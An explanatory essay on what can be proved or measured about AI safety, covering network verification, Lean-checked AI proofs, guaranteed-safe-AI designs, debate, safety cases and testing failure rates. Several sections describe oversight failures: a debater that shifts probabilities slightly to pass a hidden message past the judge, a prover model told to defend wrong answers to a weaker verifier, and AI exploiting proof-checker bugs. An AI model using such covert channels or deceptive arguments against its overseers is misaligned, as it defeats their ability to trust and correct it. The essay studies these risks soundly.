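Examining a model's internals is the most direct way to study honesty, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not rule it out. But researchers must test any method that reads beliefs from internal activity on cases where they already know what the model believes. The best test cases are probably beliefs that the model acts on as well as states.

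Labeled errors are evidence about truthfulness. They can also be evidence about honesty when the model can clearly answer the question, because a false answer is then unlikely to be an honest mistake. They do not provide this evidence about honesty for questions that are hard for the model or that nobody can label.

Abstention is most useful when a system can attach a proof to the answers it gives. But abstention also creates a new way to be dishonest, since a system could reply "I don't know" about something it knows. The proofs would not expose this, because they cover only the questions the system chose to answer.

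## What can be proved about AI within a restricted domain?

One way to get proofs about AI despite the impossibility theorems is to narrow what the proofs cover. Engineers can limit the inputs a proof covers, users can accept only claims that come with a checkable proof, and developers can build only kinds of systems that are easy to verify. Restrictions on inputs and claims already produce guarantees in practice, but restrictions on how systems are built exist mostly in theory.

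### Bounding a network's output

One simple ReLU network has one input x, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(x) and the second computes ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces any negative number with 0. The output is the first value minus the second. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. The network meets it because the output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1.

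Interval bound propagation, the method Agarwal used in his experiment, passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. Since x is in [0, 2], the first unit's value is in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 is in [−1, 1], the second unit's value is in [0, 1]. The output is largest when the first value is highest and the second is lowest, so it is in [−1, 2]. The upper end is above 1.5, so a sound verifier using these bounds must return "don't know". An output of 2 is impossible, because the first unit gives 2 only when x is 2, and the second gives 0 only when x is at most 1. The method does not rule it out because the intervals do not record that both units receive the same x.

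One remedy is to split the range. For x in [0, 1], the second unit gives 0 and the output is in [0, 1]. For x in [1, 2], the bounds on the output are 0 and 2, which is still too loose. Cutting this piece at 1.5 gives two smaller pieces, each with an output in [0.5, 1.5]. Together, the bounds on the three pieces prove the specification. This method, called branch and bound, takes little computation with one input. But halving the range of every input to an image classifier with 3,072 inputs would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers have to choose carefully what to split. They often split on whether a particular unit is on or off.

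Another remedy is to bound each unit by a line instead of a number. The second unit never gives less than x − 1, so the output is never more than x − (x − 1), which is 1. This proves the specification without any splitting, but it depends on choosing a good line. The second unit also never gives less than 0, but using that bound leads back to an upper bound of 2. The leading verifiers search for good lines automatically. In a deep network, each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before, so small errors can build up until the final bounds are too loose to prove anything.

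### The neural network verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020. The latest contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 problems in total (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The year before, there were 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

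Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving that the network meets the specification or for finding an input that violates it, and none for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as it earns for fifteen correct ones.

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had created in two months with Claude Code, came second. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. Any verifier can give a false approval if its code contains a bug, no matter who wrote it. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, but they can detect a false approval if another tool finds a real violation.

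Not every tool in the contest was a sound verifier. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs for a violation, and may approve a network if it finds none. Its developer calls these approvals "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple, which finished ninth, looks for violations and then tries line bounds without any splitting. If the bounds are too loose, it returns "unknown".

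The largest network in the contest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tools were tested on it, but they cannot reliably certify networks that large. The number of inputs matters too. One benchmark included networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, while the well-known ACAS Xu networks, which help aircraft avoid collisions, have 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark, whose design is closest to that of language models, had at most 76,000 parameters.

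The developers of the leading language models do not publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 13 million times as many as the largest network in the vision transformer benchmark.

Besides size, the difficulty of specifying the desired behavior limits what can be proved. A typical specification for an image classifier takes one image and requires that the label stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof covers every image in that small region, but no others. An equally useful region is hard to find for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. No one can yet write "the answer is not harmful" as an inequality between a network's outputs.

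A correct proof may not apply exactly to the network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic and computers round numbers. Earlier contests allowed for this by accepting as violations inputs that came within a small margin of breaking the specification. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a specification while another found a "violation" of it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a violation overturns another tool's proof only if it breaks the original specification, with no margin allowed, when the organizers run the network. This settles disputes in the contest, but the result for an input very close to the boundary can still depend on the software used for the calculation.

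### Accepting a theorem without trusting its author

In mathematics, users can get a guarantee for each claim without verifying the AI that made it. If the AI writes its proof in Lean, the user has to understand the statement being proved and trust Lean's kernel, which checks each step, but does not have to trust the AI. The same checking lets mathematicians work with people they have never met, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

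This made it possible to check a famous result quickly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people rushed to run the proof through con-leche, a new checker Breitner had created.

Only some of the claims in OpenAI's mathematics release came with such proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 papers addressing 372 problems on October 6 and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena, a blog about Lean.

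This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such mistakes. The three withdrawals came from a single error, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one of those. The better reason to trust the checked theorems is that Lean's kernel would reject any proof that relied on the wrong sign.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

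The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement is the one people have in mind. In an example from Xena, someone tries to write Fermat's last theorem in Lean as "aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3". This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed.

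Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misleading statement of this kind. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. His version replaces the exact sum with a subtraction. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 (for example, 6 − 20 = 0), so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even target from 6 upward. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, since it is a valid proof of a trivial statement. However, 3 + 3 gave the right total for only one of the 999,998 targets he tested.

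The OpenAI release contains unintended examples of a similar gap. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code and estimates that the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena suggests that the company may have released some of the work unfinished. But a reader who saw only that the Lech paper came with checked code could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the whole result.

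Even when the main theorem in Lean matches the written one, the written proof may differ from the proof Lean checked. In a simple first example from *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof, which confirmed the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

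Bastounis and Hansen found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. In one lemma, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code bound the effect of pressure with different formulas and different arguments. Bastounis and Hansen do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they argue that mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's lemmas still have to review them.

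Reading the formal statement is usually much easier than reading the proof, but not always. Xena notes that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports having met no one who claims to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully, and considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes some sense, because if a definition described the wrong group, the list of simple groups would probably be incomplete, and the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a proof could still exist if a mistake only weakened the statement.

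### Can people trust the checker?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Kumar's code exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, which made it possible to prove any statement. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

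Nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, had also accepted the disproof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concludes that independent checkers have achieved little, since he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the disproof could get past both programs only because of two unrelated bugs, and that Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before Lean's was reported, so only an outdated version of Nanoda accepted it. Paulson seems right about the historical record, but the episode shows why a second checker makes an error less likely, provided that users keep it up to date.

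A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models, supervised by Breitner, wrote a checker called con-leche and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. It assumes that set theory is consistent, so the guarantee is relative, like the logicians'. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

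Despite the worry that AI agents might exploit kernel bugs, Breitner writes that he has not yet seen one try this without explicit instructions.

### Systems designed for verification

Developers could build an AI system so that its behavior is easier to prove things about, instead of checking its answers one at a time. Melo and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that Rice's theorem rules out a general test for alignment, but point out that developers could build systems only from a finite set of operations that they have proved aligned. A program could then list an unlimited number of aligned systems. Melo and colleagues also want every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

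Proving a property for each operation separately works only if the property still holds when operations are combined. Suppose every operation of a heating controller keeps a room between 10 and 25 degrees if it starts in that range. Then any sequence of these operations does too, by induction. But if each operation is only known to raise the temperature by at most one degree, a sequence of twenty could raise it by twenty degrees. For a vaguer property such as "respects human values", it is unclear what a proof for a single operation would look like.

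Requiring a system to halt helps less than choosing its components, because other questions about systems that always halt can remain undecidable, as with primitive recursive programs. Language models already stop after a limited number of words in normal use, and this has not made them easy to verify. They are also very different from the systems Melo and colleagues describe. Their basic operations are mostly additions and multiplications, which are neither aligned nor misaligned by themselves. A model's behavior depends on billions of learned parameters, and no one has proved anything comparable about those.

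Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restricts how long a guarantee has to last. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that an attacker may have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, so it doesn't apply when the question covers only a fixed number of steps, because a verifier can run the agent for that many steps and look for violations. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island" and shows that a verifier using random choices can certify safety there in polynomial time.

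Random sampling illustrates how such a verifier can avoid trying every possible course of events. If an agent had at least a 1% chance of violating the requirement in each simulated run, there would be less than a 0.7% chance of seeing no violations in 500 independent runs. Many runs without a violation are therefore good evidence that violations are uncommon, although they cannot rule out very rare ones.

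This is closer to current practice, since developers already test agents in simulated environments. But the result covers real use only if the simulation behaves like the real environment and a program can recognize every violation. A developer can nearly meet these conditions for an agent that edits files on an isolated computer, but not for one that negotiates with people by email. A certificate for 1,000 steps also does not cover step 1,001. Nayebi gives further guarantees for agents whose goals consist of five separate parts, ranked so that deference to people always outweighs the task, but today's language models do not have goals divided this way.

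### How many questions are in a checkable domain?

Most of what people ask chatbots has no formal statement that a program could check. Usage studies give only a rough idea of how many answers could be proved, because they sort conversations by topic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that programming made up 4.2% of consumer messages, while practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The study did not cover businesses, where programming is a much larger share of AI use, but most programming requests do not come with a specification either. For consumer chatbots, the share of questions whose whole answer could be proved is probably a few percent at most.

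More questions can be checked in part than in full. If someone asks how much tax they owe, a program can verify the arithmetic in the answer, and perhaps also that the answer follows from a formal version of the tax code. It cannot verify that the person described their income correctly, or that a court would read an ambiguous rule the same way the formal version does.

It is easier to restrict a guarantee to a class of sentences than to a class of real situations. The conservation theorem for WKL₀ covers sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", and anyone can recognize that form by reading the sentence. A program can check just as exactly whether a neural network's inputs are in the certified region. But people want the guarantee to cover the real situation, which the inputs may describe incorrectly. Suppose a verifier has proved that a collision-avoidance network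 gives suitable advice whenever another aircraft is at least a certain distance away. If the aircraft is closer than that but a faulty sensor reports a large enough distance, the input is in the certified region even though the proof doesn't cover the real situation.

The opposite can happen with images. If a driver moves one step to the left, a stop sign stays the same, but nearly every pixel in a photograph of it may change by more than the certified amount. An engineer could certify larger regions, or regions defined by changes in the camera's position, but would then need evidence that these regions describe how real photographs vary. That evidence must come from measuring cameras and roads, so it is uncertain even when the proof about the network is certain.

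## What is an AI guarantee worth when it rests on an assumption?

A proof about a neural network applies to a real road only if other assumptions hold, such as that the car's sensors measure distances correctly. This is a relative guarantee, which has the form "safe if A", where A is the assumption. If the proof is correct, the chance of harm is no higher than the chance that A is false, so someone who is 99% sure of A can be at least 99% sure that the system is safe. If A is false, the proof gives no information about whether the system is safe. Some of the relative guarantees that researchers have proposed for AI depend on assumptions about physics or biology, and others on assumptions about whoever judges the AI's arguments.

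### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it does, assuming in both cases that the world model is right. Without a world model, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not what effects those outputs have.

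One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin, and to accept useful ones. Suppose the specification sets the acceptable risk at one in a million. When a customer orders a sequence, an AI constructs an argument that the risk is lower. The verifier checks this argument against the world model, and the machine makes the DNA only if the argument passes. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a bad argument would fail. But if the world model leaves out one of the ways a sequence can cause disease, the verifier may approve a dangerous order even though it checked the argument correctly.

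The verifier does not always have to supply a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count a guarantee as strong from level 8 upward. At level 8, the developer tests the system for a limited time but can calculate how much of its possible behavior remains untested. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and that bound is certain to be correct relative to the world model.

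### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that such proofs concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's coauthors, quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software would run correctly, but had not proved that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed. Dickson adds that a model needs detailed data about the starting state of whatever it describes, such as a patient's body.

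Biology is especially hard to model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the biological models the proposal calls for would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that roughly 40% of human RNA is still unexplained.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that every model differs from the world, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that cannot. The interval analyzers that engineers use on ordinary programs work the same way.

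A driverless car is approaching a pedestrian standing 6 meters from its path. Under the assumption that pedestrians never move faster than 3 meters per second, the car has two seconds to pass safely. But the assumption is false, because people can run faster than that. Raising the limit to 13 meters per second, faster than any sprinter, makes the assumption true of everyone on foot, but it leaves the car less than half a second, so the car would have to slow down for almost everybody on the sidewalk. Engineers can look for a useful compromise here, because they can measure how fast people move and how quickly the car stops.

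A compromise is much harder to find for the DNA machine. Rejecting every sequence that does not closely resemble a known harmless one would be safer, but it would also block much of the new research the machine is supposed to support. For a system that talks to people, there may be no compromise. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The obvious candidate is to assume that a reader may do anything after reading a text, but then no text would count as safe.

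Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is not convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might try. They are more convincing when they point out that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where others can challenge them.

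### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

Developers can also plan for the model to be wrong. Suppose the world departs from the model with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A short guarantee is therefore much easier to support, and they suggest that a system could switch to a safe mode at the end of each period unless the verifier approves it for another.

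They also recommend a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replied that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but this one depends on the world model, which the monitor checks while the system runs. How much the monitor helps depends on whether there is time to act. A car that meets something its model did not allow for can often stop. If the DNA machine's model is wrong, the first sign might be an illness, long after the customer has received the order.

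### What the program had produced by 2026

Dalrymple led an attempt to put these ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million for the program, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The program originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas like energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

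ARIA has since changed the plan. In November 2025 it stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for the program and moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools for modeling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then canceled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The program's design assumed that the riskiest AI might not be openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, judges in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 plan, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

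ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The team on an earlier project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Neither the plan nor the program's page reports a working AI system with a proved limit on the physical harm it can do.

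This record fits Dickson's view that proofs work better for software than for the physical world, but it is not a strong test of that view. ARIA gave up the second round because AI was advancing quickly, not because its teams had tried and failed to model physical systems. There was also better evidence that the cybersecurity work would succeed. Ammann recounts that in HACMS, an earlier American program, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. The no-crash proofs that Anthropic published with a group called Theorem in October 2026 were also about software.

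### Questioning a system that knows more

Another kind of relative guarantee needs no model of the world. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Under a good protocol, the verifier is very likely to accept a true claim from an honest prover and to reject a false claim from any prover. The chance of error is small and can be calculated in advance.

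Some models can learn to supply such proofs for their own answers. Suppose a model gives 6 as the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, along with the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so no common divisor is larger. The user can rely on the answer without knowing anything about the model.

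*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues, which apply this idea more generally. After training, the model has to convince a fixed verifier of each answer it gives. The protection against false answers holds for every possible prover, so it does not depend on how the training went. Training does affect how often the model can prove a correct answer, and that rate is known only as an average over a given range of questions. The method also needs a suitable verifier for the task, and nobody can yet write one for most of the questions people ask chatbots.

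Zhang and colleagues study verification by a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, and repeatedly checks one at random against the records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each check done correctly finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. Each passed check therefore adds a known amount of evidence, and the organizer accepts the schedule once there is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a bad schedule stays below a chosen limit if the organizer's error rate is no higher than assumed.

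Random checks work poorly in this example. With 100 requirements, an organizer who checks correctly 90% of the time needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if the organizer's errors are independent, would miss a single conflict 1% of the time. Random checks are more useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error. For example, to check a claimed product of two large matrices, you can multiply both sides by a random list of 0s and 1s and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so it passes five tests with probability at most 1/32. Zhang and colleagues, using invented but plausible figures for human error, calculate a 3.3% risk of accepting a wrong product after five such tests, compared with 6.2% for a person who does the whole multiplication by hand.

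They also ran experiments in which one language model questioned another. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions but was told to defend wrong ones. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, the number rose to 18, a difference that could easily be chance. These results do not test the theorem, because the verifier chose its own questions and carried out no prescribed checks.

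Ordinary mistakes got past the same verifier more often. When Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers unchanged, perhaps because questions that were hard for Sonnet were also hard for Haiku. On a harder set of questions, Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was correct, since it accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones.

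### Debate

A second AI can help a weak judge by looking for mistakes in the first AI's argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called "debate", in 2018. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate, a version in which neither the honest debaters nor the judge needs an unrealistic amount of computation.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes how the debate works. The question must first be written as a long series of simple steps, some of which require human judgment. A safety review of a large program, for example, might consist of thousands of small questions about the code, with a person occasionally deciding whether some behavior is acceptable. Debater A claims that following the steps would give the answer yes at least two thirds of the time. Each step produces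 a 0 or a 1, and A states the probability of a 1. If debater B doesn't object, a random draw with that probability settles the step. B can also stop the debate and dispute the probability. The judge then repeats only the disputed step many times, and rules against A if the stated probability was too far off. If B never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

By the main theorem, A has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 against every opponent if the right answer is yes. If the right answer is no, an honest B can usually defeat A, because either A reports accurate probabilities and the steps probably end in no, or A misstates a probability and B disputes it.

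The theorem assumes that the final answer is not too sensitive to the individual judgments. If the probability of each judgment changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by at most a fixed number of points, K. The number of times the judge must repeat the disputed step grows with the square of K, but not with the length of the debate. Even when K is 1, the formula gives about 20 million repetitions. If the answer is yes only when 1,000 judgments all come out yes, K is at least 233 and the number of repetitions rises to about a trillion. The constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, but no group of people could supply anything like this many judgments.

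The theorem also treats the human judgments as correct by definition, and it needs an opponent that plays to win and can find the faulty step. If both debaters aimed for the same wrong answer, B would never object. Even if B plays to win, it may be unable to find the flaw in a deliberately tangled argument. A later version, prover-estimator debate, addresses this problem by letting an honest debater win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, but only if the argument meets a further stability condition.

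Holland and colleagues show that a debater can meet all these conditions and still use the debate for a purpose of its own. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked about. In the formal version, A shifts every probability it reports by a tiny amount Δ, up to send one message and down to send the other. If Δ is small enough, B has no grounds to object and the verdict hardly changes. But over T steps, the judge's record of the debate accumulates information about the hidden message at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reveals most of the message.

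This would be slow. With K equal to 1, the largest shift that the theorem about the verdict covers is about 0.0004, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after some 6 million steps. Holland and colleagues also measure how much the record reveals, not whether it misleads the judge. They propose letting B object to a small bias that persists over many steps, which makes the signal easier to catch but gives the judge more work. Still, they are right that the original theorem protects only the verdict, not the other beliefs people may form from reading the arguments.

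### Safety cases

Most developers cannot reduce the safety of a whole system to one theorem. They can instead write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and states the evidence and assumptions behind each. Companies already write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and regulators can reject an assumption they find implausible. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

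A system might use two filters that each miss one harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss only one harmful request in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues describe calculations like this as standard practice in safety engineering. But if both filters were trained on similar data, they may miss the same requests, and the true rate could be close to one in 100. The conclusion would then be wrong by a factor of nearly 100, even though the evidence about each filter was correct.

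Other safety cases rest on the claim that a model is unable to do serious damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for AI, cites a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. This kind of argument assumes that the testers brought out everything the model can do. Even if that is true at the time of the tests, it may stop being true when someone connects the model to better tools. Researchers have also drafted a safety case based on debate. According to Holland and colleagues, it needs further assumptions about training and deployment to infer honesty from success in debates.

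A safety case also has to describe the system that people are actually using. Ammann counts this among the program's unsolved problems, since a regulator who receives a proof needs some reason beyond the text of the proof to believe that it is about that system.

### When is the assumption easier to check than the conclusion?

Gentzen's consistency proof is also a relative guarantee, but it assumes an exact statement about ordinals, which do not change, so a mathematician convinced by the argument for that statement does not have to check it again later. The assumption that a judge can recognize a bad argument leaves unclear what counts as a bad argument and how often the judge must succeed. It may also stop being true, because a judge who can cope with this year's models may not be able to cope with next year's.

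An exact assumption can still be false, as AI models showed in October 2026 when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Because the hypothesis was exact, an algorithm could refute it, and researchers could then tell which results had lost their support. If a developer assumes only that users will behave "reasonably", no incident has to count as a refutation.

The assumption also needs support independent of the conclusion. Kreisel's trick ordering lacked this, since the only reason to believe in it was that the theory in question was consistent. A safety case can contain the same mistake in a less obvious form. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous, and assumes that the tests would have found any danger present. Once the tests have found nothing, that assumption amounts to the claim that the model is safe.

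The DNA machine has a similar problem. To confirm that its world model is right, we would have to know which sequences can harm people, which is nearly the whole question the machine is supposed to answer. For the greatest common divisor, by contrast, the user has to trust only a few lines of arithmetic, however complicated the model that produced the answer. The driverless car is in between. Nobody can list everything that might happen on a road, but engineers can test the claim about how fast pedestrians move without first deciding whether the car is safe.

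Some assumptions in safety cases are like the one about pedestrians. To find out whether two filters fail independently, a developer can send known harmful requests to both and count how many get past each one and how many get past both. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever either filter changed or attackers found a new approach.

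## What can measured failure rates show?

A developer can measure a filter's failure rate by sending it known harmful requests and counting how many get through. This requires enough trials and a reliable way to recognize a failure, but no proof about the system or model of the world. The result is an estimate with a margin of error, and it holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

### What a test without failures shows

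Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, we set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trials. If the true rate were 0.3% or higher, a test of this size would produce no failures at most one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n. A single failure among the n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

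Suppose an AI system answers a billion queries a day, and its developer tests it on a million typical queries and finds no serious failure. The failure rate is then below 3 in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 serious failures a day. To show that the system fails less than once a day, the developer would need 3 billion trials without a serious failure, equal to three days of traffic. Computers could generate that many answers, but judging them at one minute each would take people about 25,000 working years.

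### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Aviation authorities wanted the chance of catastrophic failure on a flight to be around one in a billion. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a program fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

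They also examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

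The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would. Butler and Finelli add that confirming independence at very low failure rates would take as long as the test it was supposed to replace. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the versions would look independent, and the calculated failure rate would be several hundred times too low.

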